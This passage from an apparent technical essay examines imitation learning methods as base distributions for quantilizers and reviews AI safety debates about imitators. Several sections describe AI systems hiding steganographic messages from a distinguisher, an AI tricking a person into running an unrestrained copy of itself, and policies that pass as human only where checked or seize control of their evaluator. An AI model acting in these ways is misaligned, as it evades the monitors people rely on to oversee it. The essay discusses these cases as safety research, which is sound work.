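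Their proof rests on the observation that a learned reward only has to score the demonstrator above the policies found so far, so some other behavior usually scores higher. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning trains the policy toward that behavior, which may change in the next round. Ren and colleagues show that the policy only has to do as well as the demonstrator, on average over the sequence of learned rewards. This is a better target for a quantilizer's base distribution than the highest possible score, but it is only a minimum, so the policy can still score higher than the demonstrator by doing something no person does.

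HyPE trains on the mixed data directly. HyPER also learns a model of how the environment responds, then trains inside that model, where it can start from any demonstrated state. In tests on simulated robots with 64 demonstrations, both learned faster than FILTER. Swamy suspects this is because they use the demonstrator's actions as well as its states.

The maze results were less favorable to resets than the earlier results. FILTER without hybrid training scored zero. According to a footnote in Swamy's thesis, the strongest maze results in the 2023 work had used hybrid training, which that work did not mention. HyPE alone did worse than cloning. HyPE with resets in the real environment beat cloning, and HyPER matched that result with about a tenth of the interaction.

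HyPER needs less interaction with the real environment, but it still searches by trial and error inside a learned model, where the policy may also exploit the model's mistakes. For a quantilizer, this is no safer than searching in an accurate simulator and could be worse.

### Matching occupancy from recordings alone

Offline methods go furthest in cutting interaction, since they need none. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, introduced the best known, ValueDICE. It minimizes the KL divergence from the imitator's occupancy to the demonstrator's, the direction that penalizes inhuman behavior most. That divergence, with its sign reversed, equals

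min over x:  log E_dem[exp(x(s, a))] − E_π[x(s, a)]

where x can be any function of state and action. The second average normally requires running the policy. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this by writing x as a difference between two values:

x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γ · ν(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy would take there, and γ discounts later steps. If the next state is uncertain, the second term is an average. Over a run, the value subtracted at each step is added back at the next, so everything cancels except the value at the start. The second average becomes (1 − γ) · E[ν(s₀, a₀)], which needs only starting states and the policy's first actions, and the recordings supply everything else.

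The method therefore has no separate reinforcement learning loop, but its objective still favors actions based on the states they lead to. The best ν is a value function, and Kostrikov and colleagues say that the policy's part of the objective performs "exactly the RL optimization" that earlier methods did in a separate loop. ValueDICE still has the form of a search over consequences, but without the trial and error.

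In practice, little of that search happens without interaction with the environment. ValueDICE beat cloning when both had a single demonstration and no such interaction, but Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking ValueDice*, traced the difference to regularization. ValueDICE performed poorly without the regularization it normally uses. Cloning with weight decay, a standard penalty on large network parameters, did about as well as regularized ValueDICE and nearly matched the demonstrator.

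Li and colleagues explain that the offline objective covers only recorded states, so it gives the policy no guidance in other states. They prove that if γ = 0, the cloning solution is an optimal solution to ValueDICE's objective. For a related method that sums the absolute differences between occupancies, they prove that cloning is the only optimal solution with one demonstration and finitely many states. They conjecture that the same holds for other adversarial methods.

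Their experiments also change how the earlier robot scores should be interpreted. The simulated robots respond almost deterministically and always start in nearly the same position, so a clone that copies a complete demonstration rarely meets an unfamiliar state. GAIL's large advantage came from experiments that discarded most of the demonstration steps. When Li and colleagues kept only every twentieth step of ten demonstrations, ValueDICE failed even with access to the environment, while an adversarial method with a separate reinforcement learning step still worked.

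AdVIL, which Swamy and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses a similar substitution but leaves out the exponential, which is hard to estimate from a few samples. In each recorded state, it compares the value of the policy's actions with the value of the demonstrator's. It reliably matched the quality of ValueDICE with about a tenth of the compute. Unlike cloning, AdVIL can give more weight to mistakes with serious consequences. However, AdVIL, ValueDICE and cloning all belong to a class whose worst-case gap grows as εT².

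A developer who wants a base distribution without trial and error gains little from using offline occupancy matching instead of well-regularized cloning. ValueDICE's divergence suits a quantilizer, but the offline version can penalize actions a person wouldn't take only in states that appear in the recordings, so it can't penalize what a policy does after drifting into other states.

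## Does training by optimization spoil a base distribution? The safety arguments

Methods that search less also tend to correct less drift, so a quantilizer's designer has to decide how dangerous the search is. AI safety researchers argued about this in 2016, in posts and comments about agents that imitate people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference entry *Imitation-based agent*, from that June, defined such an agent as one that outputs whatever best matches the behavior of a reference human. He thought this might remove many of the bad behaviors that come from pursuing goals, and he credited the idea to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher.

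### An AI that has to pass as human

In February 2016, Houshalter posted *The AI That Pretends To Be Human* on the forum LessWrong. The post describes two AIs. The first tries to answer a question in a way that looks human and has more than a 50% chance of being accepted. The second estimates the probability that a human wrote the answer, assuming the answer is correct, so the first AI isn't penalized for solving a problem that most people can't. Houshalter expected this test to rule out manipulation and hidden programs, because people don't put such things in their answers.

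Christiano commented that the design was the same as a generative adversarial network, the kind of model behind GAIL, with an added requirement to solve the task. He considered the addition equivalent to Taylor's quantilizer. Suppose people solve a problem 5% of the time. A perfect imitator of their successful attempts gives each right answer 20 times as often as people do and never gives a wrong one. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 that scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 does the same. Christiano saw no need to make the AI aim at the task, since a developer can train it only on people's successful attempts.

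### Sudoku puzzles and cat drawings

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an undated page probably from the same spring, compares two ways of training an imitator. In adversarial training, a distinguisher, or discriminator, tries to tell the imitator's answers from a human's. In the other, the imitator produces a probability distribution over answers and is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. Cloning with log loss is an example of the second method.

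Adversarial training does better on Sudoku. Suppose people always solve the puzzles they get and the imitator usually fails. A distinguisher can detect the failure immediately by checking the rows, columns and boxes. The log loss is much less revealing. If the puzzle has 50 empty squares and the imitator gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 each time, its loss is only about 0.11 per square, but it completes the whole puzzle correctly only 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, of the time. In Sudoku we know that a perfect solver's loss would be zero. With most human behavior, nobody knows how unpredictable people are, so a developer can't tell whether a given loss comes from a nearly perfect imitator or a poor one.

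An example involving cat drawings favors the second approach. In it, people always produce photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs that contain hidden messages. If the distinguisher can't detect the messages, they don't affect the imitator's score.

Log loss penalizes hidden messages (steganography) even if nobody suspects that they exist, because an imitator's probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the imitator hides a message in half of its photographs, and such photographs practically never occur among people's. Every ordinary photograph then has half the probability it should have, and the loss rises by log 2, or 0.69, per photograph. But log loss barely penalizes an imitator that hides a message in 1% of its photographs, so Arbital overstates this approach's advantage for rare messages when it lists "No steganography problem."

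### How hard hidden messages are to find

Houshalter wanted the second AI to have more computing power than the first, so that it could catch any trick. Taylor, commenting as jessicat, objected that encrypting a message is far easier than detecting one without the key. In her example, an AI finds Bob's public encryption key on the internet, encrypts a message to him, and hides it in the least significant bits of an image, where it looks like random noise. Bob decrypts it, hoping for stock tips, and the message tricks him into running an unrestrained copy of the AI. Taylor concluded that the second AI would need exponentially more computing power than the first, and she expected the design to work only for AIs of limited ability.

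Houshalter thought this scenario extremely unlikely and pointed out that the least significant bits of a real image aren't perfectly random, so a statistical test might expose the message. In an April comment on what a distinguisher must detect, Yudkowsky (2016) guessed that finding a relevant difference would probably be easy if the AI is powerful and the difference is really important. He added that the person he was answering would call this far too hard to count on.

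Christiano generalized from Taylor's example that an AI needs to choose only one important change to a distribution, whereas a detector has to consider every change that might matter. But he doubted that this was a serious problem for pure imitation, because an AI that only imitates gains nothing by inserting a message. The problem becomes pressing when the AI also has another goal that a message could serve.

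A real case from the following year fits his account. CycleGAN learns to convert one kind of image into another and back again, and its training rewards both realistic images and accurate reconstruction of the original. According to Clark (2017), in *Generative steganography, automated data fuzzing with imgaug*, Google researchers found that it hid information about the original photograph in the image it generated, which made reconstruction easier while the image still looked realistic.

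A quantilizer also has a second goal, the score, but it uses the score only after training, to select among outputs that the base already produces. If the base never produces hidden messages, neither does the quantilizer. Reinforcement learning on the sum of a discriminator's reward and a task reward can discover a hidden message and make it common. Developers who want an adversarially trained base should therefore keep task rewards out of its training.

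### Predicting the next bit

In *A possible training procedure for human imitators*, Taylor proposed a way to avoid hidden messages. A single AI sees the beginning of a human's output and is rewarded for giving accurate probabilities for the next bit. To imitate the human, a developer samples one bit at a time from these predictions. This is behavioral cloning with access to the full history, and there is no distinguisher to fool.

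She noted that it might take more computation than the adversarial method. Suppose a person multiplies two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long, and writes down the product. A program can quickly do the same. But to give the right probability to a particular number, a predictor has to know whether it is such a product, which can require factoring a very large number on ordinary computers.

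Her partial solution was to let the AI predict some hidden structure from which the output follows. In this example, the AI would predict the two primes, which are much easier to predict one bit at a time than their product, and the program would then multiply them. During training, however, the AI must still estimate how probable it made the person's actual output. To do that, it has to find the structures that could have produced the output, which here again means factoring. A reply to her post compared the proposal to the variational autoencoder, a standard type of generative model. The reply also agreed that hidden messages look bad for adversarial methods in the limit, and added that a distinguisher's job would be trivial if it had access to the imitator's internal state.

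### A learned human model as the quantilizer's base

In April 2016, Taylor described how to combine a learned imitator with a score. Under the username jessicata, jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, considered an agent that chooses a distribution P to maximize

E_P[s] − γ · D_α(P‖B)

Here s is the score, B is the base distribution, γ sets how strongly the agent stays near the base, and D_α is the Rényi divergence, a family of distances between distributions. At α = 1 it is the KL divergence. As α goes to infinity, it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/B(a) over all options a, and the best P is a quantilizer.

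The choice of α matters most for rare options. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 has a KL divergence of 0.69 from its base and makes no option more than twice as likely, so an option with a base probability of 0.001 can rise to at most 0.002. An agent limited only by a KL divergence of 0.69 could raise the same option to about 0.165. The average departure from the base is the same, but the second agent can use all of it to make one strange option more likely.

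Taylor credits "Patrick", probably Patrick LaVictoire, who coauthored *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016) with Taylor, with the suggestion that B could be an estimate of the distribution of human actions. Taylor then used Sudoku to show a difficulty. If the AI can solve puzzles but not in the way a human does, its imitation of a human will usually fail to solve them, and so will a quantilizer on that base unless it selects very strictly. With the imitator above, which solves 0.5% of puzzles, q = 0.1 gives a success rate of about 5%. Solving nearly every puzzle takes q of about 0.005, and the guarantee then allows a 200-fold rise in harm.

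Christiano had already raised this difficulty in February, when he wrote that teaching an AI to copy a person might be harder than teaching it the task itself. He considered it the most important problem with imitation. In the Sudoku case, it affects cloning more than adversarial training, because a distinguisher that checks only the finished grid accepts a correct solution however the AI found it. Adversarial training can then put solved puzzles in the base where cloning can't. However, the base no longer copies how people work, which is harmless in Sudoku but could matter a great deal in, for example, running a company.

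Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes Christiano's remedy, in which the human also adapts. An evaluator tries to tell the human's behavior from the AI's and gives feedback to both, so the human learns to work in ways that the AI can copy. A human is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, so if the evaluator can recognize catastrophic consequences, it could use them to identify the AI. A quantilizer built on this base would have a guarantee relative to people working in the adapted way, so someone would have to check that this is as safe as the way people ordinarily work.

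### The case against searching during training

When a quantilizer uses an adversarially trained base, behavior is selected twice. Training removes inhuman behavior that the discriminator can detect, so any that remains has escaped detection. The quantilizer then selects from what remains for a high score. If the base gives inhuman trajectories probability m, the quantilizer gives them probability at most m/q, whatever the training method. But this bound describes the worst case, and the typical case may depend on how the base was trained.

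Suppose 1% of the trajectories in each of two bases are inhuman (m = 0.01), and a quantilizer keeps the top 1% of each base. In a cloned base, the inhuman trajectories come mostly from drift, and an agent that has drifted usually scores badly. If only one in a hundred of them reaches the top 1%, the quantilizer picks an inhuman trajectory 1% of the time. In an adversarially trained base, training has selected these trajectories for earning reward over many steps, so more of them may be competent. If half of them reach the top 1%, the quantilizer picks one half the time. Nobody has measured these fractions, and they would depend on how often the discriminator and the score make the same mistakes. They probably share many mistakes if a developer trains both on the same human judgments.

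The main reply is that occupancy matching gives the search a safe target, because the optimum is an exact match with people. A better search with a better discriminator therefore brings the policy closer to people. More optimization of a task reward makes a policy less human, because the reward is usually highest for behavior far from what people do. Retraining the discriminator also removes exploits as they appear, as it did for simulated chat users, but it can't remove a difference that no discriminator we can train in practice would detect.

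Current methods also stop well short of the optimum when they imitate people. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) tested several imitation methods on a simulated robotic hand, using 25 episodes that a person recorded in virtual reality. GAIL performed poorly after a million steps, which agrees with what Orsini and colleagues found for human demonstrations. The paper also measured how far the states each agent visited were from the recorded states and, for comparison, how far five of the human episodes were from the other twenty. A designer could make the same comparison for a quantilizer's base, because recordings can't show that a policy is closer to people than people are to one another.

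### A learned reward in unfamiliar states

Inverse reinforcement learning produces an explicit reward function, which a developer can use to plan in new situations. In those situations the reward is a guess, and planning favors plans for which the guess is too high. If the planner supplies the base distribution, the base contains the same failure that a quantilizer is supposed to prevent.

Adversarial imitation avoids this form of the problem, since a developer normally discards the discriminator and keeps only the policy. But the policy may have learned to try to pass as human. It would then behave like a person wherever a check seemed likely and might behave differently elsewhere. A commenter on Houshalter's post raised the related concern that the first AI has a reason to seize control of the second if the second is a separate machine, and suggested making the second AI a calculation that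 the first one runs.

Adversarial imitation, as researchers now practice it, gives a policy little opportunity to adopt its reward as a goal and seize control of it. The discriminator's output changes the policy's parameters after a run, so the policy has nothing to seize during the run. The reward also changes in every round and becomes flat near an exact match, so no version of it would be a stable goal. However, a policy with the goal of passing as human would earn a good reward in every round, so a changing discriminator doesn't rule out that goal. Both arguments are speculative, because the experiments on drivers and chat users did not test whether the policies had goals.

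### Trial and error

Occupancy matching has to try actions to learn that they are bad. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues point out that AI systems can be dangerous during training because they haven't yet learned to avoid harmful actions. They thought that in reinforcement learning without a model of the environment, the only way to prevent every catastrophe was to have a human ready to intervene.

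At one decision per second, such supervision would take 289 days without a break for GAIL's 25 million steps on the HalfCheetah robot, which was only imitating a simple running motion.

Simulators remove most of this danger, and good ones exist for traffic and games. But a simulator for a general-purpose quantilizer would have to model how other people react. That model would also have to be learned from recordings, and its errors would become errors in the environment. This happened on the simulated highway, where a policy that drove well among replayed cars drove worse when imitators also controlled the cars around it.

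Cloning involves no trial and error during training, but this only postpones some of the danger. An agent with a cloned base doesn't encounter the states it drifts into until it acts in the real world, where its guesses have consequences. Running the clone in a simulator before release gives much of the same protection as occupancy matching, at least for failures that someone thinks to look for.

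### Cloning people who plan

Besides drifting and leaving some probability on inhuman behavior, cloning might produce a goal-directed agent even though its training involves no search over consequences. David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, argued this in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). If a developer trains a flexible model to imitate human decisions, and the model favors simple explanations, it should end up approximating the process that produces those decisions. Because that process includes planning, the model could become a planner.

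Krueger worried that the learned planner may be better than a human one. People plan with limited memory, habits and odd biases, all of which take a lot of information to describe. A nearly perfect planner may be simpler, so a model that favors simplicity might learn one and treat human mistakes as noise. Krueger allowed that errors in imitating a human may be relatively harmless and the approximation good enough.

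The amount of data should limit this effect. Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to describe a human bias, and leaving it out makes the model's predictions worse by 0.01 bits per decision. After more than a million decisions, a model that includes the bias is the better explanation. Common biases therefore favor the human-like planner. Krueger's argument is stronger for biases that rarely affect recorded decisions, and those could become important when an agent gets options that the recorded people never had.

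The argument also applies to occupancy matching, since its policies imitate the same people. It gives no reason to prefer adversarial training. Reinforcement learning adds another way for a goal to develop, because it makes actions more likely based on their consequences.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, answer Krueger's argument and five others that a very advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Two of the others are that a model might only pretend to share its training objective and that an imitator might develop a goal-seeking subroutine. Their main point is that supervised learning optimizes for being indistinguishable from humans, which is a safe target, so anyone who predicts a disaster must justify every step very carefully.

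That point about the target also supports occupancy matching, because adversarial training also aims to make the imitator indistinguishable from people. The paper defends only supervised learning, which doesn't act in the world during training. Its conclusion is also too narrow for a quantilizer's designer, because an imitator that poses no risk of extinction may still cause accidents somewhat more often than people do, and a quantilizer can multiply that rate.

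### Penalizing departure from an imitator

Cohen and Hutter also co-wrote *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which shows how an agent that stays close to an imitator can still exploit the imitator's mistakes. The two papers are compatible because an imitator can be safe when a developer samples from it directly but unsafe once another process optimizes against it.

Their remedy replaces the ordinary imitator with the pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns, and uses the remaining probability to ask for help. The paper proves that, if the correct model is among the plausible ones, penalizing an agent for departing from this imitator restrains it at least as strongly as penalizing it for departing from the demonstrator. The pessimistic imitator follows the principle "Don't do anything I might never do", whereas an ordinary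 imitator forbids only what the agent knows the person would never do.

The same idea works for a quantilizer. Let L(a) be the pessimistic probability of option a and P(a) the human probability, so that L(a) ≤ P(a). If the quantilizer goes down its ranked list until it has collected a total of q from L, it picks option a with probability at most L(a)/q, which is at most P(a)/q. So the original guarantee relative to people holds with a learned base. If L adds up to less than q, the agent uses the remaining probability to ask for help. For example, with q = 0.1 and a total of 0.05, it asks half the time.

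The pessimistic imitator leaves more probability unassigned as the task gets longer. If the plausible models disagree enough to leave 1% unassigned at each step, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, is still assigned after 100 steps. In an extreme case in the paper, the imitator gives every outcome zero probability, so no agent can stay close to it.

Since the exact method takes too much computation, a developer would have to approximate it with several separately trained policies, which helps only where they make different mistakes. Adversarially trained policies that share a discriminator, or whose discriminators lack the same inputs, will tend to share the mistakes that went undetected. Cloned policies can also share mistakes, particularly in states that none of the recordings cover.

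### What Carey's quantilizers used as a base

Carey selected the best recorded episodes and trained his quantilizers by behavioral cloning on only those, much as Christiano had suggested in 2016. The quantilizers did not sample from a separate model of human behavior.

This order leaves very little data. At q = 0.01, Carey had about 38 episodes left in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. The Video Pinball network had to learn the game from four episodes, so a weak result there is little evidence about quantilizers with a good base.

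Selecting before cloning has the same worst-case error as selecting afterwards, if error is inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. Suppose cloning from N episodes leaves a probability m on inhuman trajectories. Selecting the top fraction q from that clone can raise this probability to m/q. Selecting first leaves qN episodes, and cloning from these also gives an error of m/q. But selecting first can't favor cloning mistakes that score well, because it happens before cloning introduces them. It does require recordings of people doing the task that the score measures, whereas an agent with a general base can quantilize for a new task.

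The Hopper experiment also departs from the theory in how it chose actions. The robot has three joints, and a separate network predicted whether a person would move each joint backward, forward or not at all. Carey used the average predicted movement instead of drawing one of the three options at random. If people move a joint forward half the time and backward half the time, the average is no movement, which none of them chose. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on sampling from human behavior, and averaging can produce actions people don't take.

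In Carey's theory, quantilization is the wrong method when the part of the goal that the score omits can reduce true performance by no more than a known amount, because either fully optimizing the score or imitating people then gives a better guarantee. Quantilizers are for cases where the unstated harm could be very large and human behavior shows how to avoid it. *When to use quantilization*, a forum post that uses the same definitions, explains the assumption behind this. A teacher may forget to mention some possible failures, but should not leave out the mistakes that the teacher often makes. A learned base weakens that assumption, because it may often make mistakes that the teacher never makes and has no reason to mention.

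### A quantilizer on an occupancy-matched base

No published experiment appears to have run a quantilizer on an occupancy-matched base. The closest work uses cloned policies. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) clones the policy that produced a dataset and estimates the future reward that follows each action under that policy. It then trains a new policy by cloning only the recorded actions whose estimated reward reaches a chosen quantile for that state. This resembles a quantilizer that selects one action at a time, so its departure from the base can multiply at every step. The tests use standard datasets for learning from recordings and measure how much reward the policy earns, but testing a quantilizer requires a score that omits something harmful.

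Carey notes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) independently arrived at quantilization as a way to plan inside a learned model of the environment, though they did not analyze in much detail why it worked. In traffic simulation, CRAFT filters the moves of CAT-K, a driver model trained on its own runs. This is the nearest thing to a quantilizer with a base trained that way, though CAT-K learned from recorded corrections and not from a discriminator.

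The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run on a small problem. A researcher would record people doing a task, train one base by cloning and another by occupancy matching on the same recordings, and give both quantilizers a score that leaves out some harm. The researcher would then measure, as q shrinks, that harm and how often each agent does something no person did. If the problem has finitely many states, the algorithm from *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* could compute the quantilized policies, which would separate the faults of each base from errors in selection. The problem would need to include both mistakes that a person can undo and mistakes that no one can, because the two kinds of base should differ most on the ones that can be undone.
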